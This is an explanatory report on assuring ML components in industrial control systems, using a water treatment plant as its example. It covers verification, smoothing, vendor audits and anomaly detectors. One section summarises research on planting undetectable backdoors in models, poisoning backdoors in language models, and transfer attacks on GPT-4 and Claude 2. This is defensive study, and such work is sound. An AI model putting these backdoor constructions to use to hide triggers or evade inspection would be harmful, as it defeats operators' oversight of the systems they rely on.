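Bound propagation carries ranges through the network layer by layer. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the dose lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to show whether the dose can fall below 0.5, because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 1 at once, which cannot happen. Branch and bound splits the problem at *x* = 0. When *x* is positive, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 and the dose lies between 1 and 2. When *x* is negative, *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and the dose has the same range. Together, the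 two cases prove that the dose never falls below 1. Real tools use tighter bounds than these, but may need a very large number of splits.

Each calculation uses the weights, so it cannot be done on a sealed device. Queries can find a forbidden case but cannot show that none exists. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries supports a guarantee without further assumptions about the model. Testing every combination of 12 sensors at ten levels each would take a trillion queries, or about 32 years at 1,000 a second, and would still miss the values between those levels.

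Size is probably a lesser obstacle for plants than rounding, since the contest's benchmarks included image networks much larger than a dosing model needs to be. Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software version that judged each counterexample, because a case close to the boundary can pass on one system and fail on another. Similarly, a controller that stores the weights at lower precision runs a slightly different function from the one in the verified file. An engineer could allow for this by proving a stricter limit than the plant requires, but would need the vendor to explain how the controller rounds.

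### What an operator can do from outside

Monitoring is the simplest option. CISA and its partners advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components with time stamps, so that they can trace decisions afterwards. Their example is a system that predicts equipment downtime from read-only data, with a statistical test to flag predictions outside the usual range. Monitoring works on a sealed device if the operator can record both its inputs and its outputs. In water treatment, the log would show an unusual dose, but it would not show that an ordinary-looking dose was wrong for the water arriving that day.

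Engineers can also attack the model from outside, using only queries. Casper and colleagues list several such methods, including evolutionary search and transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the tester builds a substitute model, uses its gradients to find damaging inputs, and tries those inputs on the real target. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way, with openly available models as the substitutes. The water works could train a substitute on its own historian data. A successful attack would be clear evidence of a weakness, but a failed one would be only weak evidence of robustness, since the substitute may not share the sealed model's weaknesses.

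Randomised smoothing offers something closer to a proof. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the answer that the model gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the most common answer has probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up has probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, Cohen and colleagues prove that no change smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) · ( Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>) )

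can alter the smoothed answer. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it applies to a sealed device.

For the dosing model, each sensor can be scaled so that one unit is its usual standard deviation, with *σ* set to 0.5. If the model chooses the same dose band for 90% of the noisy readings and another band for the remaining 10%, *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The guarantee covers the combined size of all the changes, so an attacker could shift one sensor by 0.6 units, or four sensors by 0.3 each, without changing the answer.

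The operator can't know the two probabilities exactly and has to estimate them from samples. Even if the model gives the same answer for all 100 noisy copies of an input, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that *p*<sub>A</sub> exceeds 0.933, which limits the radius to 1.5*σ*. A radius of 4*σ* takes about 100,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues used that many to certify ImageNet photographs, which took 110 seconds per photograph. A prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds.

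Whether a plant can wait for repeated queries depends on how fast its control loop runs. If a sealed device answers each query in 10 milliseconds, 100 queries take one second, and a PLC on a 10-millisecond cycle would miss 100 cycles in that time. A dosing recommendation that changes every few minutes could wait the 10 seconds that 1,000 queries take. Certifying with 100,000 queries would take about 17 minutes, so it belongs in offline tests.

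The method also abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions, so the plant needs a safe response to them. Smoothing works well only if the model handles noisy inputs accurately, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such inputs. The owner of a sealed device cannot retrain its model this way. Without this training, the guarantee would still hold, but the guaranteed answer might be wrong.

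The radius may also be too small for a plant. An attacker who controls a level sensor can report any value, whereas someone altering a photograph usually keeps the change small to avoid notice. Simple limits such as MinMax would catch extreme values. But neither method protects against shifts larger than 0.64 standard deviations that stay within the normal range, whose edge may be several standard deviations away.

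### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

There are theoretical limits to what either kind of access can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from a paying customer who checks it with black-box access.

The construction uses digital signatures. The trainer creates a secret key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them, then builds the checking step into the model. The model treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the model answers as usual. The trainer can change the last few digits of an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever answer the trainer chose. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find any input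 on which the altered model differs from the original. This holds as long as one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

An inspector with the weights might notice the checking step, because this construction does not hide it. A different construction hides the backdoor from white-box inspection too. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which a network's first layer is random numbers and training fits only the last layer. The trainer replaces the random numbers with others that look random but share a secret direction. Adding that direction to any input reverses the model's answer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the two sets of numbers, even with the full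 weights and training data. The researchers obtain a similar result for a simple network of another type, under a different hardness assumption.

Certificates of robustness face the same problem. A customer could receive a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even though a slight change to any input can change its answer. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rewrite any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

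These results are a weaker argument against inspecting plant models than they may appear. The white-box constructions cover networks with one hidden layer of random features that are not trained further, and the work left open whether they extend to ordinary deep networks. The proofs also concern what happens as inputs grow large. A dosing model with 12 readings of 16 bits each has 192 bits of input, too few for a common digital signature, which takes several hundred. A model that reads an hour of sensor history or a camera image has far more room. This type of backdoor is therefore probably hard to hide in a model with so few input bits as the dosing model, though such a model can still contain a cruder one.

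*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a still narrower threat, in which attackers can only add wrongly labelled examples to the training data. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the trigger rose together when the trigger was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

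The proof requires white-box access and labelled triggers, which a defender might have only after an incident. It also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as a dishonest vendor could. Access to the weights is therefore most useful when the operator trusts the vendor but not everyone who supplied the vendor's data. If the operator distrusts the vendor, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest controlling the training process instead. The operator would supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the vendor ran the agreed training. Producing that proof takes much more computation than the training itself, and the method suits an operator who rents computing power better than one who buys expertise.

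Smoothing may still neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, if the hidden trigger is smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a larger trigger.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues want outside auditors to be able to examine a model's weights. An auditor who can only send queries has to think of the right ones, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the flaw. With the weights, the auditor can alter values inside the network, which sometimes exposes backdoors and rare failures that are hard to trigger through inputs. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. They think any audit report should state how much access the auditors had.

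Cen and Alur (2024), by contrast, argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least black-box access, and that full access to the training process is often unnecessary. Black-box results show what the system does, reveal no trade secrets and cost less to obtain. The same test also works after the developer changes the model, which is useful for a plant whose vendor sends updates. They accept that queries cannot show whether a developer followed good practice, and that some audits need more access.

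To decide how much more, they treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor states a presumption, such as "this model is safe", sets the acceptable rate of error, and asks what evidence could overturn the presumption. Suppose the water works wants to know whether the model recommends an unsafe dose in at least one in 1,000 ordinary situations. If 3,000 randomly chosen situations produce no unsafe dose, the water works can rule out a rate that high with about 95% confidence, without access to the model's weights.

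The calculation fails when an attacker chooses the situation. A backdoor triggered by one reading in a trillion would almost certainly go undetected in the 3,000 tests, but would work every time the attacker used it. The difference between ordinary and attacker-chosen situations explains much of the disagreement. Cen and Alur's case is strong for accuracy and safety in normal operation, while Casper and colleagues' is stronger for tampering and deliberate attack. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from image and language models.

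An operator may also need to know what the vendor has already done, because defences can interfere with each other. For *Landseer*, Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026) built a system for testing combinations of defences. Of the 35 published defences they examined, 11 had no public code and six more would not run properly. Eight of the 15 pairs they compared with earlier findings conflicted, meaning at least one measure of performance fell by more than 2%. Adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors from a finished model, but combining it with a defence that cleaned the training data first improved both measures.

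All of these tests used one small image classifier, and the researchers dropped four defences because they worked on tables of data, which is the form most plant data take. The exact pattern may therefore differ for a dosing model. Still, most of the defences act before, during or just after training, when only the vendor can apply them. An operator who adds another without knowing which defences are already in place may weaken the model.

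### Contracts, escrow and inspection under secrecy

CISA and its partners list several things that operators should demand from vendors. Besides details of the AI features and the right to switch them off, the list covers:

- notice when the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice or act wrongly;
- the supply chain of each model, including where it is hosted;
- a policy on where plant data go, how they travel and who may train on them;
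- an answer on whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection.

The agencies also recommend an inventory of software components, known as a software bill of materials (SBOM). If researchers found a backdoor in a public model, the water works could use an SBOM that named the model to check whether its device contained that model. But the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software, and the agencies refer readers to a paper by the G7 countries for possible additions. An inventory that lists only ordinary software libraries would not identify the model or its training data. None of the listed terms includes the weights.

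Software escrow could let an independent agent inspect a model without the vendor disclosing its weights to the operator. Normally, the agent holds a copy of the vendor's code and releases it if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For a model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the training code and preferably the data. The usual release conditions do little for an operator who wants to scan a new model before installing it. A contract could instead let the agent run agreed scans and proofs on the deposited model and give the operator only the results.

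Casper and colleagues describe other ways for outsiders to inspect a model without taking a copy. A vendor could offer a remote interface that runs the auditor's tests, including those that use gradients, while the weights stay on its own servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model first. Designing the interface is still a research problem, and it needs care because some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Inspectors could also work in a secure room at the vendor's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under non-disclosure clauses and, in the United States, legal rules on independence.

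| Arrangement | What it adds for the operator | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and proof of audits | Warning of faults that the vendor finds | The operator relies on the vendor's own checks |
| Bill of materials | A way to trace known faults to a product | It may not name the model or its data |
| Escrow | The weights if the vendor fails; earlier checks if the contract allows | The deposit may be incomplete or out of date |
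| Remote interface | Backdoor scans and attacks that use gradients | A vendor must build it, and it may leak the weights |
| Inspection on site | Scans and formal proofs by independent experts | Repairs still depend on the vendor |

Third-party inspection looks most promising for small operators. A vendor may sell the same model to many plants, so one inspection could serve all of them, and no plant would need its own specialists. Each plant would still need a way to confirm that its device runs the inspected model. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would work if the device can report one that the vendor cannot fake. Every update would change the fingerprint and require another inspection, which adds to the work of approving a retrained model.

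It is hard to judge how far vendors of industrial equipment accept such terms, because the guidance does not require them to report which requests they have agreed to. Experience with general AI developers is discouraging. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. They expect developers to keep restricting access unless the law requires more. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

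Some vendors may also lack the skills to do the checks themselves. Kakkad and colleagues cite interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine-learning engineers and incident responders could not properly secure their models. Separate interviews with 72 practitioners found low awareness of the threats. Neither study was about industrial vendors, but both are a reason to ask what a vendor's audit tested before accepting it as proof.

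Law could make some disclosure compulsory. The EU's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity as high-risk. As Cen and Alur summarise it, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and again after any substantial modification. Either the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment, depending on which technical standards exist. If the provider assesses its own model, the operator gains legal assurance that someone has checked it but still has no independent view of the weights.

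## Can a detector work without labelled attacks?

Many AI-based detectors need recorded attacks, which plants almost never have. One-class detectors avoid this by training only on normal operation, and one of the simplest performs about as well as a much more elaborate detector on a common benchmark. An operator can therefore run a detector without labelled attacks, but will find it hard to tell how good it is. The operator can use normal data to measure how often the detector raises false alarms, but not how many attacks it misses, and needs both figures to choose its settings well.

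### Why plants have so few recorded attacks

Serious attacks are rare. Vardhan and colleagues documented 69 high-impact incidents from 2010 to 2025, about four a year across all the industries they cover. Smaller incidents are more common, but a typical waterworks may run for decades without an attack that reaches its pumps.

Even a plant that has been attacked may have little data to train a detector on. Many PLCs keep almost no logs, so investigators rely on network captures and SCADA records, if anyone kept them. They then have to decide which packets came from the attacker. The intruders who caused the 2015 power cuts in Ukraine had spent months inside the distribution companies' networks, and much of their activity there may have looked like ordinary use. Victims also have reasons to keep such recordings private, since the recordings show how someone got in.

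An operator could stage its own attacks, but making a realistic recording of chlorine overdosing requires overdosing the water. Researchers therefore stage attacks on testbeds such as SWaT. These recordings rarely suit another plant, because a water level that is normal in one tank would overflow another.

### How many attacks a supervised detector needs

Wolsing and colleagues measured how much a shortage of attack examples matters. Their dataset came from a miniature gas pipeline with a pump, a release valve and a pressure sensor that communicate over Modbus. It contains 274,628 packets, of which 60,048 belong to attacks of 35 types. They trained a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. They kept the amount of normal traffic the same and increased the number of attack packets in training from one to about 48,000.

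They scored the detectors by precision and recall. If TP is the number of attack packets that a detector flags, FP the number of normal packets it flags by mistake, and FN the number of attack packets it misses, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of attacks caught.

With all the training attacks, the random forest reached a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 0.987, and the support vector machine reached 0.885 and 0.924. Recall fell almost linearly as the number of training attacks fell, and with 5,000 attack packets the random forest caught only about 44% of attacks. Those 5,000 packets still gave it an average of 143 examples of each attack type, far more than any real plant is likely to have. Precision barely changed, probably because the detectors still had all the normal traffic to learn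 from.

The number of examples needed varied widely between attacks. One attack, which clears a controller's registers, uses a Modbus function code that never appears in normal traffic, and the random forest learned to recognise it from three examples. A list of permitted codes would catch this attack without machine learning. Another attack falsifies sensor readings, and both detectors kept getting steadily better at catching it as the researchers added examples.

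Wolsing and colleagues think this steady improvement means that the detectors mostly memorise, recognising little beyond the exact misbehaviour they have seen. The experiment covers one small testbed and two algorithms, so the figure of 5,000 would not apply to other plants. The experiment probably overstates how well the detectors work, because the researchers split the packets at random, as the original studies had done. Near-identical packets from the same kind of attack could therefore appear in both training and test data.

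### Attacks left out of training

Concern about memorising is older than most industrial detectors. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued, according to Wolsing and colleagues' summary, that machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences. A spam filter is trained on many examples of spam and flags similar messages, but an intrusion detector has to detect attacks that may resemble nothing in its training data. Sommer and Paxson were writing about computer networks in general, and industrial researchers could reasonably hope to do better because plant traffic is much more regular than office traffic.

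Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested that hope on the same gas-pipeline data. The dataset groups its 35 attack types into seven categories. Kus and colleagues removed one category at a time from the training data and measured how many attacks in that category a detector still caught. The detectors were a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network that reads packets in sequence.

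The worst result came from a category of commands that change control parameters. The random forest caught 97.8% of these packets when it had trained on the category and 2.2% when it had not. For commands that change the state of devices, the neural network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Detection was better for categories that resembled others in the training data, and the random forest still caught every packet with a malicious function code.

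Removing one attack type at a time from the training data helped to explain the pattern. Three attacks in the data send random pressure values. Two of them send values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10<sup>31</sup>, and all three detectors caught most of these even when the attack that sent them was left out of training. The third sends values within the normal range, such as 7.52, and the detectors caught far fewer of those. A check on minimum and maximum pressure would also have caught the out-of-range values.

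Kus and colleagues concluded that these detectors behave much like older signature-based detectors, which match traffic against a list of known attacks. They also trained each detector on one attack at a time and found that this seldom helped it recognise others. An operator who managed to record one real attack might therefore have thousands of labelled packets but be protected only against a repeat of that attack.

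### Training on normal operation only

One-class detectors are not trained on known attacks, so they cannot memorise them, but Kus and colleagues note that they generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms than supervised detectors. Wolsing and colleagues tested four one-class detectors, including the MinMax limits and invariant mining described earlier.

| Detector | What it learns from normal operation | Settings to choose |
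|---|---|---|
| MinMax | The lowest and highest value of each sensor | 2 |
| Invariant | Rules that always hold, such as "when the inlet valve opens, the level rises" | 10 |
| TABOR | How each reading usually moves over time, which states occur together, and the normal limits | 7 |
| Seq2SeqNN | How to predict the next readings from recent ones | 6 |

TABOR could learn, for example, that the tank at the water works usually fills for 30 minutes and then drains for several hours. If the inlet valve is still open after 40 minutes, TABOR raises an alarm, even if the water level is within its limits. Seq2SeqNN is a neural network that raises an alarm when its predictions differ too much from the sensor readings.

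The tests used three public datasets from water systems, SWaT (36 attacks), WADI (14) and BATADAL (12). Each includes attack-free data for training. Wolsing and colleagues gradually shortened this training data to see how much the detectors needed. On SWaT and BATADAL, half was nearly always enough. On WADI, Invariant and Seq2SeqNN were still improving as the training data approached its full length, so even the full recording may have been too short for them.

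Shortening the recording often made performance drop suddenly rather than gradually, perhaps because it removed one particular event. If the water works flushes its filters once a month, a three-week recording might not include a flush, and the detector would then flag the next one as an attack. The operator can't easily tell in advance whether a recording is long enough. A recording also goes out of date as the plant changes.

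### Choosing settings brings the labels back

Researchers often combine precision and recall in one figure, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector with perfect precision that catches one attack in ten scores 0.18, whereas a simple average of precision and recall would be 0.55.

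Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random combinations of settings for each detector on each dataset. On SWaT, TABOR's best F1 score was 0.79 but its median was 0.15, so an engineer who picked settings at random would usually get a detector that hardly worked. For two of its settings, changing one also alters the best value of the other. MinMax had a median of 0.80 and a best score of 0.82. It performed poorly with very small margins, but once the margin was large enough, its exact size made little difference.

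A plant that can't tune its detector would therefore do much better with MinMax, even though TABOR's best score is almost as high. This is encouraging for the redesign view because it shows that a detector can be both easy to configure and competitive. But an operator could learn from only a few papers which detectors have this property. Invariant's designers, for example, reported a recall of 0.47 on WADI, but Wolsing and colleagues got a median of 0.20 across the settings they tried. They suspect that the designers had tuned the settings to the dataset, which requires labelled attacks.

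Wolsing and colleagues found that settings borrowed from another plant did no better, on average, than random ones. They applied each detector's ten best combinations from one dataset to the other two, and the scores averaged 0.18 below the best achievable. Results varied. Invariant's settings from SWaT gave a median of 0.35 on WADI, above the 0.25 expected from random settings but below the best of 0.50. TABOR's settings from WADI gave only 0.23 on SWaT.

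Some evidence suggests that settings matter less than this. In 2022 Clement Fung and others at Carnegie Mellon University examined detectors that learn to reproduce normal readings and raise an alarm when they fail to. They found that performance stayed mostly stable as the settings changed. Wolsing and colleagues reply that their own experiments covered more varied detectors, and that Fung's group had used attack samples to choose the range of settings to test. Both findings could be right, since some families of detector may tolerate a wide range of settings once someone with labelled attacks has found that range.

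An operator without labelled attacks can still train a detector on part of its normal data, run it on the rest, and choose the tightest settings that keep false alarms tolerable. For MinMax at the water works, this means shrinking the margin until ordinary noise starts to set off alarms. But the method measures only false alarms, and two settings with the same false alarm rate may differ greatly in the attacks they miss. Wolsing and colleagues suggest another compromise, using a few reference attacks to choose the settings. They did not test whether settings chosen this way would also catch other attacks.

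### What the benchmark scores leave out

All these results depend on a few datasets. Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 publications and found that 509 had tested their detector on only one dataset. Two datasets, SWaT and the gas pipeline, appeared in a fifth of the publications. Two-thirds used no public data, so outsiders can't easily repeat their tests. Code is also hard to obtain. When Kus and colleagues asked for the code behind four recent publications, they got one reply, a refusal. They then tried to rebuild the detectors themselves but could not reproduce the published results.

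The two popular datasets suit different kinds of detector, which makes it hard to compare the detectors fairly. The gas-pipeline dataset repeats each attack many times, as supervised training requires, but has no separate attack-free recording to train a one-class detector. SWaT has seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks, but each attack happens only once. The network data also come from a narrow part of industry, because most studies of network traffic use Modbus, which has about 10% of the market.

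Lamberts and colleagues are equally critical of the metrics. They counted 186 different ones, and 157 publications reported no figures. A detector that raises an alarm every second has perfect recall, but at least a fifth of the publications that reported recall gave no measure of how the detector handled normal data.

Nearly 90% of the metrics in use, including precision, recall and F1, score every packet or second separately, which works badly for long attacks. If a test has one ten-hour attack and nine 20-minute attacks, a detector that catches only the long one has a recall of 77%. In SWaT, one attack is also much longer than the others, and Wolsing and colleagues say that missing it sharply lowers a detector's F1 score. MinMax's score of 0.80 may therefore depend heavily on a single attack. Metrics that account for time exist, but Lamberts and colleagues found the newer ones in only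 16 publications.

A more recent criticism is that normal operation and attacks often come from separate recordings, made on different days and perhaps with different equipment running, so a detector can score well by learning which recording a sample came from. Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, looked for this problem in ProvICS, a dataset from a testbed with real controllers and a simulated chemical reactor. One recording has 52 hours of normal operation, and another has 21 hours that include 32 labelled attack actions.

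They first compared the normal recording with the part of the attack recording before the first attack. They measured how well each detector separated the two using the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random sample from one group a higher score than a random sample from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors using data from computers, controllers and network traffic had AUCs between 0.944 and 0.998. Neither group contained an attack, so these detectors were detecting the change of recording.

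Ozbek and colleagues then compared attacks with normal periods from the same recording. Scores fell for every type of data. The AUC of a detector that combined all the computer and network data fell by as much as 0.54. Physical readings from the reactor, which had looked weaker than network data in the usual comparison, became the best single source.

The change may not be due entirely to the recordings, because the aftermath of an attack can make nearby "normal" periods look abnormal and so lower the score. On HAI, another industrial dataset, the differences were much smaller and sometimes went the other way. The problem varies between datasets, but a high score from separate recordings is weak evidence until someone has checked for this problem.

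### False alarms over five years

Attacks also make up a far larger share of benchmark data than of a real plant's data. In the gas-pipeline data, 22% of packets belong to attacks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these packets and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one normal packet in 1,000. Out of every 1,000 packets, it would flag 198 attack packets and fewer than one normal packet, a precision of 99.6%.

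The same detector would look very different at the water works. If it makes one decision a minute for five years, it makes 2,628,000 decisions. Suppose that one attack occurs in that time and lasts 60 minutes. The detector correctly flags 54 of those minutes. It also flags about 2,628 normal minutes, so its precision is

54 / (54 + 2,628) = 2%.

The detector has the same error rates as before, but attacks are much rarer. With those error rates, a detector that decided once a second would raise 60 times as many false alerts as one that decided once a minute.

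For half its alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only 54 minutes in five years, or about one every 34 days. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, the operator would need about 100 days of normal running without a false alert, assuming false alerts occur independently. Most research settings are much looser. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026), for example, sets the alarm threshold so that 5% of the training data exceed it. This is a sensible way to compare models without attack labels, but at one decision a minute it would mean 72 minutes of false alerts a day.

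Control-room staff don't have to investigate each flagged minute separately, though. Software can merge alerts that occur close together into one incident, or wait for several flagged minutes in a row before alerting anyone. How much each method helps depends on whether false alerts are scattered or come in runs. The table below assumes that the software merges alerts less than ten minutes apart.

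| How the software reports alerts | How false alerts occur | False incidents in five years | Real incidents | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges nearby alerts | Scattered at random | About 2,600 | 1 | 0.04% |
| Merges nearby alerts | In runs of 20 minutes | About 131 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Also waits for three flagged minutes in a row | Scattered at random | Almost none | 1 | Nearly 100% |
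| Also waits for three flagged minutes in a row | In runs of 20 minutes | About 131 | 1 | 0.8% |

Raising an alarm only after three consecutive minutes of alerts filters out almost all random false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per minute, the chance of three false alerts in a row is one in a billion, while an attack that the detector flags in 90% of minutes will almost certainly produce three in a row. But many false alarms at a real plant have lasting causes, such as a sticking valve or an unusual maintenance job, and waiting doesn't remove those.

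Merging flagged minutes into incidents makes the work more manageable even when it lowers precision. If false alerts come in runs of 20 minutes, staff would deal with one false incident every two weeks instead of ten flagged minutes a week. The real attack would also appear as a single incident, so precision would fall from 2% to 0.8%. The plant would still need enough staff to handle the incidents.

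Detectors also differ in how much work each incident takes. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, point out that machine-learning detectors of this kind do not identify which sensor or actuator was manipulated, so staff struggle to find the cause. MinMax at least identifies the sensor that left its range.

Grouping can also make a poor detector look good. Ozbek and colleagues combined all four types of data in one detector and set its threshold to flag 1.4% of normal training data. On the test recording, it was in alarm for 93–95% of the time outside the labelled attack actions. It caught 96.3% of the attack actions if any overlap with an alarm counted as a detection, but only 12.3% when each alarm could count for just one action. One alarm lasted 3.8 hours and overlapped with several actions. Ozbek and colleagues say their one-to-one count is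 deliberately strict, and some of the alarm time may reflect the lasting effects of attacks. Even so, control-room staff would have no reason to act on an alarm that is almost always on.

### Artificial attacks

If real attacks are unavailable, an engineer could create artificial ones by editing a recording of normal operation. At the water works, for example, the engineer could freeze the level reading at 1.8 metres for half an hour, label that period as an attack and check whether the detector flags it. This takes little effort, poses no risk to the plant and gives an estimate of how many such changes the detector misses.

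This method is weak because the rest of the plant does not respond to the edit. In a real attack, the PLC would receive a reading of 1.8 metres and keep the inlet valve open, and the extra water would affect later stages of treatment. In the edited recording, the valve opens and closes as it did on an ordinary day. A detector may catch the mismatch between the valve and the false reading in the edited data, then miss a real attack, in which the two are consistent. A simulator could include these effects, but only if it models the plant accurately.

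Wen and Chen ran an experiment of this kind with faults instead of attacks. They inserted ten types of artificial disturbance into electricity readings from 12 building meters and tested several forecasting models, which raise an alarm when a reading differs from the forecast. Sudden spikes and drops were fairly easy to detect, but all the models did badly on readings that froze, went flat or responded late. An attacker who wants to hide what is happening in a tank would probably use these harder-to-detect changes, so a test set of mostly spikes would make the operator overconfident in the detector.

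Wen and Chen treat their results as a measure of sensitivity to each disturbance, not as evidence that the models would find real faults. Tests with artificial attacks need the same caution, because they can show that a detector misses a certain kind of change, but a good score covers only the changes someone thought to insert. The results on memorising also suggest that a supervised detector with artificial attacks in its training data may learn to recognise the editing. Kus and colleagues noted in 2022 that other researchers had proposed adding artificial attacks to datasets, but that nobody had examined the effect on detectors trained on them.

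### Rules from physics

Physical laws offer a way to detect some attacks without any examples. Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level. If *h* is the reported level, *q*<sub>in</sub> and *q*<sub>out</sub> are the flows in and out, *A* is the tank's floor area and Δ*t* is the time between readings, a detector can calculate

*r* = (*h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *h*<sub>*t*</sub>) − Δ*t* · (*q*<sub>in</sub> − *q*<sub>out</sub>) / *A*.

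In normal operation *r* stays close to zero, apart from measurement noise. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, and water flows in at 60 cubic metres an hour and out at 30. The level should rise by five centimetres a minute. If an attacker freezes the reading at 1.8 metres, *r* reaches −5 centimetres after one minute. With a sensor accurate to one centimetre, the detector can raise the alarm almost at once, while a tank three metres deep would take 24 minutes to overflow.

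MinMax would miss this attack because 1.8 metres is a normal level. Engineers can also set the alarm threshold from the known accuracy of the instruments, which avoids much of the tuning problem. But an attacker who also falsifies the flow readings can keep *r* near zero, and a leak or a worn flow meter will cause false alarms. A tank is also unusually simple to model. Disinfection chemistry depends on temperature, acidity and whatever is in the water that day, so an equation for it would be less exact and would need a looser threshold.

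Invariant mining tries to find such relationships automatically. Most of the settings that Wolsing and colleagues tried gave good F1 scores on SWaT, but the method did much worse on WADI. Training on SWaT took up to 11 days for a single combination of settings. In ProvICS, physical readings became the most useful data once the comparison stayed within one recording, which gives some further support to monitoring the process itself. Both studies used relationships learned from data, so neither shows how well equations written by the plant's own engineers would perform.

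### Pre-trained models

The newest proposal is to use a time-series foundation model, a large neural network that a developer has already trained to predict the next values in many kinds of measurements from many sources. An operator could apply it to a plant's sensor readings without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use.

Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tried this on SWaT with TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google. They gave it the last 100 readings of each sensor, had it predict the next 32, and treated a large error as a sign of an attack. The F1 score was close to zero, even though they had used the labelled attacks to choose the best threshold.

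The model failed because it forecast the attack readings too accurately. Its error rose sharply when an attack began and again when it ended, but was close to zero in between. At one reading a second, it took less than two minutes for all 100 readings the model forecasts from to come from the attack, and the model then predicted that the attack would continue. A frozen level reading is particularly easy to predict.

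Uray and colleagues also passed the model's internal representation of the readings to an isolation forest, a one-class method that looks for points that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest. This version did train on normal data from SWaT, and it scored 0.480. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older technique, scored 0.833. PCA learns how the sensors usually move together and flags readings that don't fit. Its picture of normal operation stays fixed, so an attack remains abnormal for as long as it lasts.

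Scores also transfer poorly between studies. In their comparison, a basic check for readings outside the normal range scored 0.231, barely above the 0.218 of random guessing. MinMax, which works on the same principle, had a median of 0.80 on SWaT in Wolsing and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the margin and in how each group prepared the data may explain the gap, but an operator who read only one of the studies would get a very different impression of the method from one who read only the other.

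Wen and Chen found a similar pattern outside water treatment. A small neural network trained on 512 short stretches of normal data detected wear in simulated aircraft engines with an AUC of 0.957, while the better of two methods using a pre-trained model called MOMENT reached 0.731. A simple one-class method detected faulty pumps by sound with an AUC of 0.694, compared with 0.550 for MOMENT. Pre-trained models did better only on the building meters with artificial disturbances, and the difference was small. TimesFM scored 0.724 and the best conventional model 0.704. None of these tests involved cyberattacks.

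Size also matters if the detector is to run close to the process. MOMENT took up about 138 megabytes, 10,000 times as much as the small network, and was about 45 times slower on the same graphics card when handling one sample at a time. Normal data are the one kind of data most plants can record, so avoiding training on them helps the operator little.

These results cover a few models used without adaptation, and fine-tuning them on a plant's own data could give different results. Uray and colleagues cite a contrary result from ChronosAD, which did well across many benchmarks by using a different pre-trained model to extract features. They can't tell whether the difference comes from the model, the data or the detector that uses the features.

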